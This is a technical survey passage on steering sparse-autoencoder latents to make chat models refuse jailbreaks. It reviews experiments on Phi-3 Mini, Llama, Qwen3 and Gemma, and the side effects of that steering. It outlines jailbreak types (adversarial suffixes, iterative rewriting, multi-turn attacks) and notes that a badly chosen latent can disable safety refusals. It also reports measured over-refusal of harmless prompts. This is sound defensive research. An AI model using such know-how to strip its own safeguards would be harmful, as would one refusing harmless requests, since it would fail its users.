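Amplifying a latent associated with refusal can make a chat model decline many more harmful requests. In most tests it has also made the model decline more harmless ones, and strong settings have lowered scores on knowledge and arithmetic questions unrelated to safety. The method is appealing because safety training has already taught most chat models to refuse, and a jailbreak works by keeping that behaviour from starting. Holding the refusal latent on might therefore let an operator stop disguised requests without finding every latent for harmful content. The user would also get a clear refusal instead of the confident wrong answers that came from clamping biology latents below zero.

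### Where the edit is largest

Clamping a refusal latent to a high value makes a small change where the latent is already strongly active and a large one where it is off, the reverse of deletion. Some invented values show what this means for three requests:

| Request | Refusal latent | Change when clamped to 12 | Change when multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 4 | +8 | +8 |
| Harmful but disguised | 1 | +11 | +2 |
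| A recipe | 0 | +12 | 0 |

Clamping the latent changes the recipe most, even though the recipe needs no change. Multiplying the latent leaves the recipe unchanged, but it barely affects the disguised request, which the operator most wants to catch.

### The experiment on Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI tested clamping on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that had already had extensive safety training. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream after layer 6, with 24,576 latents, of which 32 may fire on a token. They chose layer 6 because the SAE's training loss there was far lower than at the other layers they tried. This criterion is questionable because the best reconstruction in the *Safe-SAIL* comparison came from an SAE with no usable safety latents.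 Layer 6 is also early in a 32-layer model, whereas Arad and colleagues found the latents with the clearest effect on Gemma-2's output in the last third of the network.

The researchers asked the model how to make an incendiary weapon, and it refused. They found 52 latents that fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each one to 12 in turn and measured refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many disguised ones. Only 13 of the 52 raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts above the unsteered 57.5%, and four of those raised it by less than a percentage point, so most latents that are active during a refusal do little to cause it. Latent 22373 had the strongest effect, raising the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to 97%, followed by latent 20528 at 84%.

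The main tests used clamps of 10 and 12 on latent 22373. For comparison, the researchers also tried a system prompt that told the model to act responsibly and to refuse repeated attempts to get around its rules. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing.

| Setting | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
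|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.33% | 6.03% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Latent 22373 at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Latent 22373 at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Latent 20528 at 12 | 79.10% | 19.47% | 34.40% | 57.51% | 76.88% |
| Both latents at 12 | 98.81% | 90.26% | 69.60% | 25.97% | 8.34% |

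Clamping latent 22373 to 10 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 32 points and refusals of safe ones by 35. Raising the clamp to 12 added 5 points on unsafe prompts and 28 on safe ones. The unsafe refusal rate minus the safe one, a simple measure of how well the model tells the two kinds apart, was 52 points without steering, 50 at a clamp of 10 and 28 at 12. Steering therefore made the model more likely to refuse in general and, at the higher setting, much worse at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones.

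These rates probably overstate what ordinary users would experience, because WildGuard's safe prompts include role-play requests written to look like jailbreaks, and XSTest's contain many alarming words. The researchers also chose the latent and the clamp values on a sample of WildGuard's test prompts, which may make the WildGuard results look slightly better than they should.

The system prompt had almost no effect on MMLU or GSM8K, but it stopped far fewer unsafe WildGuard prompts than steering did. It also caused more over-refusal on XSTest than either clamp on latent 22373. An operator who cares most about answer quality would still prefer the system prompt.

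Multi-turn conversations gave less reliable results. A language model played an attacker who began with innocent questions and worked towards a harmful request over at most ten turns. The attacks succeeded in 56% of conversations without steering, 43% at a clamp of 10 and 33% at 12. With the system prompt, the rate was 29% in one run and 71% in another, where the team used what appears to be the same prompt as a baseline for another method. O'Brien and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign of how hard it is to rely on a language model as the judge. This gap is larger than any effect of steering on the average success rate, so these results don't show which defence is better.

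### Checking where the lost accuracy came from

The researchers found no refusals in any of the three benchmarks, so refusals do not explain the drop on MMLU. The steered model answered the questions but got more of them wrong. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than the other options, although the correct answers are spread fairly evenly. Accuracy fell in every broad subject category. It dropped from 81% to 27% in high-school world history, and from 89% to 41% in marketing, a subject with little that a model should refuse. One GSM8K question describes a building with 15 floors of 8 flats each, three quarters of them occupied, and asks how many are empty. The correct answer is 30, but the steered model answered 270.

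To check whether the SAE's imperfect reconstruction had caused the damage, O'Brien and colleagues ran the model on the reconstruction with nothing clamped. MMLU fell only from 68.80% to 66.46%, and GSM8K rose from 82.50% to 85.67%. The steering experiments added the reconstruction error back, so imperfect reconstruction should have hurt them even less, and nearly all of the damage therefore came from the clamp.

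Clamping a latent can lower benchmark scores without making the model more cautious, so the damage isn't limited to refusal, where added caution might itself make a model less useful. Latent 216, one of the 52 listed, makes the model talk about Western philosophy, and clamping it could lower scores more than clamping the refusal latent did. When asked how to cancel a mobile phone subscription, the model discussed Kant's idea of the noumenal self. It also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In the trial on 250 WildGuard prompts, clamping this latent lowered refusals of unsafe prompts to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones to 30%, perhaps partly because the judge counted some evasive philosophical replies as refusals. One example isn't enough to tell how common such damage is.

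The team also tried multiplying the latent, which in principle has no effect on prompts where the latent is off. It had to use very large factors because the latent's original value was close to zero on most prompts. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged at 67.73%. It raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8% but did not change refusals of unsafe ones. At a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy was 1.8%, far below chance, so most replies presumably no longer contained a valid answer. The latent must have been slightly active on ordinary exam questions, since multiplying zero would not have changed the answers.

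### Milder settings

Latent 20528 looks better than latent 22373, which the team selected for its main tests. Clamping 20528 at 12 widened the gap between refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts from 52 to 60 points, so the model became better at distinguishing the two. MMLU still fell by 11 points, about as much as with 22373 at 10, although the model refused twice as many safe WildGuard prompts with 22373. Accuracy loss and over-refusal are therefore partly separate problems, and a team that measures only one could choose the wrong latent. Clamping both latents at 12 was by far the worst option, as the model refused 90% of safe WildGuard prompts and scored close to chance on MMLU.

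At lower strengths the two latents together did much better against one kind of attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when an attacker adds it to a harmful request:

| Clamp on both latents | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.75% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| 4 | 13.00% | 65.79% | 84.46% |
| 5 | 8.00% | 64.22% | 83.70% |
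| 6 | 3.25% | 61.67% | 81.65% |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these strings work by suppressing refusal, which would explain why slightly amplifying refusal is enough to counter them. But the program searched for the strings on the unsteered model, so an attacker who could search on the steered model might find strings that still work. The test also doesn't measure how often the model refuses safe prompts at these steering strengths.

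Low clamps did little against a different attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Without steering, the attack succeeded 91% of the time. Clamping latent 22373 to 6 reduced this only to 82%, while a clamp of 12 reduced it to 10%. Stopping attacks that depend on wording and context instead of odd strings thus seems to require clamps strong enough to damage the rest of the model's behavior.

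The team repeated the single-turn experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again with an SAE at layer 6. The results for the better of two refusal latents are more encouraging than those for Phi-3 Mini:

| Clamp on latent 28305 | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 8.00% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
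| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 5.60% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 8.00% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 9.60% | 53.13% | 7.05% |
| 4.0 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 15.20% | 40.04% | 0.38% |

(A shorter table in the same paper gives 60.65% for safe XSTest refusals at 2.5. That is the GSM8K score, so it looks like a misprint.)

With the clamp at 1.5, Llama's refusal rate rose 13 points on unsafe WildGuard prompts and 4 points on safe ones, while its MMLU score fell about 2 points. An operator could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but the margin for error is small. Between 2.5 and 3.0, GSM8K accuracy fell from 61% to 7%, while MMLU fell only 6 points. A team that tuned the clamp on multiple-choice questions alone could end up with a model that can solve few school maths problems.

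All of these settings steer on every prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried steering only when a classifier had marked the prompt unsafe, which avoided most of the losses.

### Spreading the change over many latents

The damage may occur because too much of the change is concentrated in a single latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) instead steer tens to hundreds of latents and adjust each one less. They argue that earlier studies found SAE steering ineffective because those studies selected only a handful of latents and may have relied too much on the latents' labels.

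Their method, called CC-Delta, doesn't look for refusals at all. It compares the same harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak. The words of the request are identical in both, so any difference in the latents on those words comes from the surrounding text. For pair $i$, the method averages the latents over the request's tokens in each version and subtracts:

$$d^{(i)} = \bar{z}^{(i)}_{\text{alone}} - \bar{z}^{(i)}_{\text{in jailbreak}}$$

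The method discards latents that differ in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the template, and keeps those that shift consistently in one direction according to a statistical test. It ranks the remaining latents by median shift relative to spread and takes the top $n$. During generation, it adds $\alpha$ times each selected latent's average shift to that latent's activation. If a latent averages 3.0 on the request alone and 1.0 inside the jailbreak, the shift is 2.0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the method adds 1.0, which partly restores the activation that the jailbreak suppressed.

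In Llama 3.1 8B, all of the top 25 latents were weaker inside the jailbreak, and only six fired there. That fits the idea that jailbreaks work by switching off a normal response. The latents' labels hardly suggest refusal, so an auditor would learn little from them about why the model had refused. The top one concerns freedom of speech and assembly, but others concern musicians, health-conscious drinks and web frameworks, and some have no recorded activations to describe. Assogba and colleagues say that interpreting the latents individually remains difficult.

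The researchers tested four chat models against twelve jailbreaks, seven of which they had held out when selecting latents. Their safety score is 100% minus the average harmfulness rating that two automatic judges gave the replies. The table shows the safest setting at which no measure of usefulness fell by more than 10 points, alongside a defence that only adds a reminder to the prompt to behave responsibly. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, such as those about format or length.

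| Model | Safety, undefended | Safety, CC-Delta | Safety, reminder | IFEval before and after CC-Delta | MMLU before and after CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9% | 63.3% | 60.1% | 65.7%, 56.4% | 56.8%, 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 81.1%, 71.9% | 72.3%, 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 74.1% | 77.3% | 84.5%, 77.7% | 68.2%, 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 80.2%, 72.8% | 74.3%, 73.7% |

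MMLU scores held up much better than they did in Phi-3 Mini at a clamp of 10, though the safety gains here were also modest. Most of the performance loss was in instruction following, which dropped by 7 to 9 points in every model. The reminder caused almost no loss, and on Llama it was also the safer of the two methods.

Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta, their SAE method, with the same kind of average shift applied to the raw activations, which is the most important comparison for SAEs. At the 10-point limit, the two were about level on Gemma-2-9B, and CC-Delta was 3 points safer on Gemma-2-2B, 7 on Llama and 13 on Qwen. It also did better on the held-out jailbreaks in all four models. Another method without an SAE came within 2 points of CC-Delta's safety on Qwen and preserved slightly more usefulness. Sparse latents therefore seem to help in some models, but a similar result is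 possible without them.

Without the limit on lost usefulness, safety rose to about 99% in every model, but fluency fell from near 100% to 20% or less, and to zero in two models. As in the SCAR experiment, gibberish scored well on safety because it is harmless.

None of these tests measures refusals of safe prompts, and even the fluency ratings come from replies to harmful requests. CC-Delta could therefore preserve a model's knowledge and still make it refuse many of XSTest's harmless questions. Assogba and colleagues warn that it can suppress legitimate requests if an operator applies it too strongly.

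### A random latent as a control

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured refusals of safe prompts by chat versions of Qwen3. They also steered with a random latent to check whether the choice of latent matters.

They took their candidate latents from a single refusal, as O'Brien's team had, but chose the layer differently. They computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts at each layer, then picked the layer where removing that direction most reduced refusals with little effect on harmless replies. This was layer 18 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and layer 19 in the 4-billion-parameter one. They then added a fixed multiple of one latent's decoder direction at every token except the first.

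| Model and test set | Safe prompts refused, before and after | Unsafe prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 4.4%, 9.6% | 59.5%, 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 4.3%, 18.3% | 26.3%, 40.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 0.9%, 10.6% | 41.7%, 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 3.2%, 51.6% | 68.5%, 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 4.4%, 30.7% | 40.5%, 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 0.8%, 28.5% | 76.0%, 93.0% |

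In the smaller model, the difference between refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests grew on two of the three test sets and stayed the same on WildGuard. In the larger model it shrank on all three. The mixed set is the most worrying for a chatbot operator because its safe half consists of everyday instructions with no alarming words. Qwen3-4B went from refusing fewer than 1 in 100 of these to refusing more than 1 in 4. He et al. wanted the steered model to refuse every request, harmful or not, so this counts as success by their standard, though it would not for a moderation system.

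Steering with the random latent instead reduced refusals of unsafe prompts almost to zero, for example from 76% to 1.2% on the mixed set in the larger model. So a large vector in an arbitrary direction doesn't produce the refusal latent's effect. It also means that an operator who steers with a badly chosen latent could switch off the refusals that safety training put there.

How dangerous that is depends on what the model wrote instead, which the test doesn't measure. The test counts any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, even if the reply then complies. A reply without such a phrase counts as a non-refusal, whether it is broken or a helpful answer to a dangerous request. The steering experiment also didn't test knowledge or reasoning, so its better figures for the smaller model don't show that the model was still useful.

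As with the other models, the effect depended on steering strength. Refusals of unsafe prompts peaked at a steering coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell almost to zero at higher values. CorrSteer's refusals also collapsed at double strength. Refusal steering can therefore fail by being too strong as well as too weak, so turning it up in response to a new attack may leave the model less protected.

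### Refusal together with suppression

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that pushing a model towards refusal can fail because the model still has strong support for the harmful answer. Their method weakens that support and pushes towards refusal at the same time.

For the first part, the unsteered model starts its reply, and the method uses attribution to rank latents by how much they support those opening words. It then deletes the top-ranked latents while the model writes its reply again from the beginning. For the second part, the researchers built 16 examples of refusals from four instructions and four fixed answers. They scored each latent by

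$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{refusal}} - \max(\mu_{\text{neutral}},\ \mu_{\text{harmful}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the latent's average activation on one kind of answer. A latent for polite phrasing that averages 3.0 in refusals and 2.9 in neutral answers scores only 0.1. One that averages 3.0 in refusals, 1.0 in neutral answers and 0.5 in harmful ones scores 2.0. The method adds a multiple of this score to the best latents for a fixed number of tokens at the start of the reply, when the model settles on refusing or complying.

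The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model that has not been trained to act as an assistant. The researchers wrote 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks and revised them until the model complied about 90% of the time. They sorted the replies into harmful answers, clear refusals, other safe replies and collapsed text. "Refusal latents only" is their adaptation of O'Brien's method. The collateral effect measures unintended changes to the model's output.

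| Method | Harmful replies | Clear refusals | Collapsed replies | MMLU-Pro | Collateral effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Refusal latents only | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 46.3% | 16.6% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

Amplifying refusal latents alone cut harmful replies by 25 points but did not increase refusals. Most of the reduction came from replies that collapsed into broken text, so a study should count refusals and broken replies separately. Phi-3 Mini and Llama did refuse more when O'Brien's team steered them, probably because they had more refusal behaviour to amplify than this base model. A random latent changed almost nothing in this model, unlike in Qwen3, but it also had few refusals to lose.

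REINS turned most of the harmful replies into refusals. When Ding and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, deletion alone mostly produced safe replies that weren't refusals, and pushing toward refusal alone left many replies harmful. The researchers had written their own test set around this model's weaknesses, but REINS also beat the other SAE methods on three public collections of harmful requests.

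Without the gate, REINS had the largest collateral effect of any method in the table, and it also refused more of the safe prompts that the researchers wrote to match the harmful ones. This may be partly because its ranking of latents for deletion has no term for whether the opening words are harmful. On a harmless question, it would delete latents that support the correct answer.

The gate turns REINS on only when a prompt's latents resemble an average pattern for harmful prompts. This brought MMLU-Pro back to 49.9%, reduced the collateral effect to 0.1% and kept over-refusal close to that of the unsteered model. REINS kept nearly all of its safety gain because the gate opened on most of the harmful prompts in the test. REINS gives no protection against harmful prompts that do not open the gate.

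## Why changing a latent alters harmless behaviour

The gate in REINS avoids collateral effects by not applying the edit to most harmless prompts, but it doesn't make the edit more precise. There is reasonably good evidence for two causes of this imprecision: a latent's decoder direction overlaps with those of other latents, and a strong edit pushes the activation outside the range that later layers normally receive. Harmful and harmless text may also depend on the same latents, although this is almost untested. A harmful concept may also be spread over many latents or missing from the dictionary. This doesn't alter harmless behaviour directly, but it makes small edits ineffective, so engineers use larger ones.

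### Overlapping directions

The SAE that O'Brien and colleagues trained on Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 decoder directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. At most 3,072 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of these have to overlap. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are two directions of length 1, adding $c$ units along $d_i$ changes the activation's projection on $d_j$ by

$$\Delta_j = c\,d_i^{\top}d_j$$

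The product $d_i^{\top}d_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. For random directions in 3,072 dimensions it averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018. Clamping an inactive latent to 12 adds 12 units, so the projection on a random direction shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Among 24,576 random directions, about 66 shift by more than 0.65, or three standard deviations:

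| Units added along one direction | Standard deviation of the shift | Random directions that shift by more than 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 66 |
| 18 | 0.32 | about 1,100 |
| 24 | 0.43 | about 3,300 |

Increasing the edit from 12 to 24 units doubles every shift, but 50 times as many directions pass the threshold of 0.65. That value is arbitrary, but any part of a network that responds only above some threshold would behave similarly. This may be one reason why models keep working for a while as an edit grows and then fail quite suddenly.

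Related decoder directions in a real dictionary overlap more than random ones would. Evan Duan measured this overlap for 300 latents in each of four models in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026). The middle column gives the average absolute cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbours. The last column gives the largest overlap one latent would typically have if all directions in a dictionary of that size were random.

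| Model | Measured overlap with nearest neighbours | Largest overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.08 |

At an overlap of 0.26, adding 12 units shifts a neighbour's projection by 3.1, about fourteen times the standard deviation of the shift for random directions. The neighbours of a threat latent probably include latents for anger, official warnings and violent fiction. If so, the damage would fall mainly on harmless texts about those subjects, few of which appear in a general-knowledge benchmark. The geometry alone isn't enough to predict how serious the damage is, because that depends on how strongly later layers respond to the neighbouring directions.

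### Activations outside their normal range

David Louapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct keep bringing up the Eiffel Tower, as Anthropic had done with Claude and the Golden Gate Bridge. He steered the model by adding one SAE latent's direction to the activation vector at layer 15, which typically has a length of about 15. Adding much less than half that length hardly changed the replies, and adding much more made the model write strings such as "E E E E E". The tower appeared in otherwise readable replies only when he added about half the typical length, or roughly 7.5 units. The latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data was 4.77, so the steering that worked was about one and a half times that maximum.

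Even at the best setting, the steered replies scored about 1.0 out of 2 for fluency and 1.5 for following the instruction, as judged by a language model. The unsteered model scored close to 2 on both. The right strength also varied between prompts. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious change at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. An operator who sets one strength for all users would therefore break some replies and leave others unchanged.

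The length of the added vector is only part of the explanation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length did. This gap disappeared when researchers based the random changes on the difference between two real activations. Models therefore seem more sensitive to changes in directions along which their activations vary than to changes in arbitrary directions. A decoder direction is likely to be one of these more sensitive directions, since the SAE learned it from real activations.

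The usual explanation for the gibberish is that later layers receive activations unlike those in training. Clamping a latent to −20 is an obvious case, because ordinary text never gives a latent a negative value. This explanation is plausible, but most of these experiments increase both the size of an edit and its distance from normal activations at the same time. A cleaner test would compare edits of equal size, some ending inside the normal range and some outside it.

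### Side effects inside the usable range

Staying within a safe range of strengths does not prevent every collateral effect. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, which is much larger than most models studied in this field, with 29 latents related to social bias and political views. They added each latent's direction at factors from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Results were similar on a set of medical research questions. The factors are on the study's own scale, so they can't be compared with clamp values for other models.

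Within the usable range, several latents changed answers on subjects outside their labels. Raising a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The immigration latent changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. A moderation team could stay within the range that preserves MMLU performance and still change the model's answers on political questions.

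Overlapping directions could explain these results. The model may also have learned that people who hold one of these opinions often hold the other, in which case even a perfectly precise change to one would affect both. Preliminary experiments by Durmus and colleagues give the second explanation some support, because changing the model's views through the prompt had off-target effects comparable to those of steering. They sampled ten answers per question, so their measurements are noisy, and they steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered.

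The study also found that raising a latent for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy on the bias test stayed about the same. Side effects therefore vary greatly between latents, and some may be small enough to accept.

Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé III distinguish three things that a precise edit should preserve: general abilities such as fluency, related behaviours that keep the model under control, and those same behaviours when the input changes. Their test case is steering that reduces over-refusal. The steered model should still write well and refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. MMLU's knowledge questions cover only some general abilities, so a team that checks nothing else would miss failures in the other two categories.

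### Latents that harmful and harmless text share

Deleting a latent would damage harmless text that depends on it, even if decoder directions never overlapped and every edit were small. For example, Farrell and colleagues clamped a latent to spoil an answer about bats and antibiotic resistance, but that latent fires on natural selection in general. Similarly, a model may use many of the same latents whether it is explaining how to mix two chemicals safely or dangerously.

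Shared use is the most intuitive of the causes but has the least direct evidence. The closest evidence is that Phi-3 Mini over-refused and lost accuracy after its refusal latents were amplified. But those edits were strong, so overlap and abnormal activations could have caused much of the damage. To isolate shared use, researchers could delete a harm-correlated latent only on harmless texts where it fires, leaving everything else at its natural value. They could then compare the resulting loss with the loss from deleting an equally active latent for another subject.

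A latent's decoder direction may have an effect that its label, or the text it fires on, doesn't suggest. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered Gemma-2-2B with one latent at a time, then ran the SAE on the text the model wrote to see which latents had become more active. One latent fires on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which often come next in a date. Another latent fires on "say", and steering with it increased the activity of a latent for "hello". Chalnev and colleagues chose the month example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common this is. A latent that fires on threats might similarly help the model predict the victim's reaction, in which case deleting it would change the reaction but not the threat.

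Some of this is avoidable, because an engineer doesn't have to steer with the decoder direction. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear rule that predicts the effects $\hat{y}$ of any vector $v$:

$$\hat{y} = vM + b$$

The matrix $M$ has one column, $M_j$, for each latent $j$. To make the model write about the concept of latent $j$, they use the vector

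$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

The first term points in the direction that most increases latent $j$ in the text the model then writes. The bias $b$ contains the effects that steering vectors share regardless of their direction, and the second term subtracts a direction that tends to produce those effects.

The tests covered nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. Each text received a score from 0 to 1, calculated by multiplying its topic rating by its coherence rating. At the best strength for each topic, the new vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.13 for decoder directions and 0.22 for a difference of means. For London, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.54. So part of SAE steering's poor record comes from the choice of vector. These tests added harmless topics to texts of 32 tokens, so they don't show that the method could remove a harmful topic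 cleanly.

### One concept spread over many latents

As an SAE's dictionary grows, it may split one concept into several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* by using the task of identifying a word's first letter, which has clear right answers. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs. A moderator who finds all the parts can still change them together, as Goyal, Rathi and colleagues did when they combined the directions of several toxicity latents. The edit fails when the moderator mistakes one part for the whole concept.

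Absorption is harder to notice. In another of the SAEs, latent 6510 fires on words that start with "S", but not on "short". A second latent, 1085, fires on "short" and also encodes that the word starts with "S". Its direction has an overlap of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's overlap. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually fires on other "S" words, so it contributes a similar amount.

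Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by deleting latents. Deleting latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other latent did. After they removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe, deleting the rest had no significant effect, so the model had been relying on the absorbed part.

The reason is the pressure towards sparsity. Suppose "starts with S" has direction $g$, the word "short" has direction $s$, both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The activation for "short" is then $g + s$, and the SAE can reproduce it in two ways:

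| Solution | Latents that fire | Total activity (the L1 penalty) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each concept | 2, each at 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One latent along $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1, at 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The second solution is equally accurate and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

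They did not test harmful concepts, but those could easily have the same structure. A particular slur is nearly always an insult, so an SAE could absorb the "insult" direction into the slur's own latent, and the general insult latent would not activate on that word. Deleting the insult latent would then have no effect on this slur. Deleting the slur's latent would remove the insult, but also much of what identifies the word, which the model needs to explain to a user why the word is offensive. Absorption also affects detection, because a detector that read only the insult latent would miss the slur.

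### Harmful content outside the dictionary

The reconstruction error may hold harmful content that no latent represents. Engels and colleagues studied this error in three models by training a linear map to predict it from the original activation. The map typically explained about half of the variation in the error, with a range of 15% to 72% depending on the SAE, whereas it could not have predicted random noise. They conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn large parts of the activation space.

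Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. Large SAEs performed poorly on mostly the same passages as small ones. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, with the number of active latents fixed, the part of the error that a linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. Leaving out either this part or the predictable part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the part left out.

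Engels and colleagues did not look for harmful content in the error, so the link to moderation rests mainly on Smith and colleagues, who got weaker results when they probed the reconstruction for harmful intent. Adding the error back after an edit protects harmless behaviour, but it also preserves any harmful content in the error. Dropping the error could remove that content, but it would also change the model's behaviour on every text, including harmless text.

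### Changing few latents or many

These causes combine into a dilemma. If an operator changes only one or two latents, harm can still reach the output through other parts of a split concept, through latents that absorbed it, or through the error. If the operator changes many, the activation moves further and more harmless concepts shift with it. Changing $k$ latents by $c$ units each, with an overlap of $\rho$ between every pair, moves the activation by

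$$c\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

With $c = 12$, this gives:

| Latents changed | Total movement, no overlap | Total movement, overlap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 27 | 38 |
| 25 | 60 | 159 |

Latents for parts of the same harmful concept are likely to overlap, so the last column is probably more realistic. The operator can compensate by changing each latent less. With 25 overlapping latents, changing each by about 0.9 units would keep the total movement at 12. CC-Delta similarly adjusts many latents slightly, and it preserved knowledge scores fairly well.

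Changing more latents helps only if they add something the first one lacks, as Gemma's split toxicity latents did. When Louapre steered with several Eiffel Tower latents at once, it worked only marginally better than steering with one well-chosen latent. An operator can't tell in advance whether another latent will help, because its label doesn't show how much of the concept the other latents already cover.

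### Predicting side effects before steering

If some latents cause less damage than others, it would help to identify them before running a full set of tests. Duan tried to do this with statistics that need no intervention. These include how much a latent's direction overlaps with neighbouring directions, how often the latent fires and with which others, and how strongly its direction would affect the model's word predictions if it reached the output directly.

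To get the true side effects, he added one unit of each latent's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured two things. Stability is the degree to which the change in the model's word predictions points the same way in every passage. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

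A value of 1 means that all the changes lie along one line. Collateral spread is the number of latents at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the predictions. Without that division, a latent could seem to have few side effects only because steering with it did almost nothing.

The statistics predicted how many later latents would change, with rank correlations of 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.56 and 0.63 in the other three models, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. How often a latent fires was a poor predictor by itself. The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 small it was overlap with neighbouring directions, with a correlation of 0.47, which is some of the best evidence that overlap contributes to side effects. In Pythia and Llama it was the direct effect on word predictions, and in Pythia the geometry of the directions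 barely predicted how far side effects spread.

Duan then ranked latents he had not used for fitting, and compared those with the cleanest predictions to those with the messiest on new passages:

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
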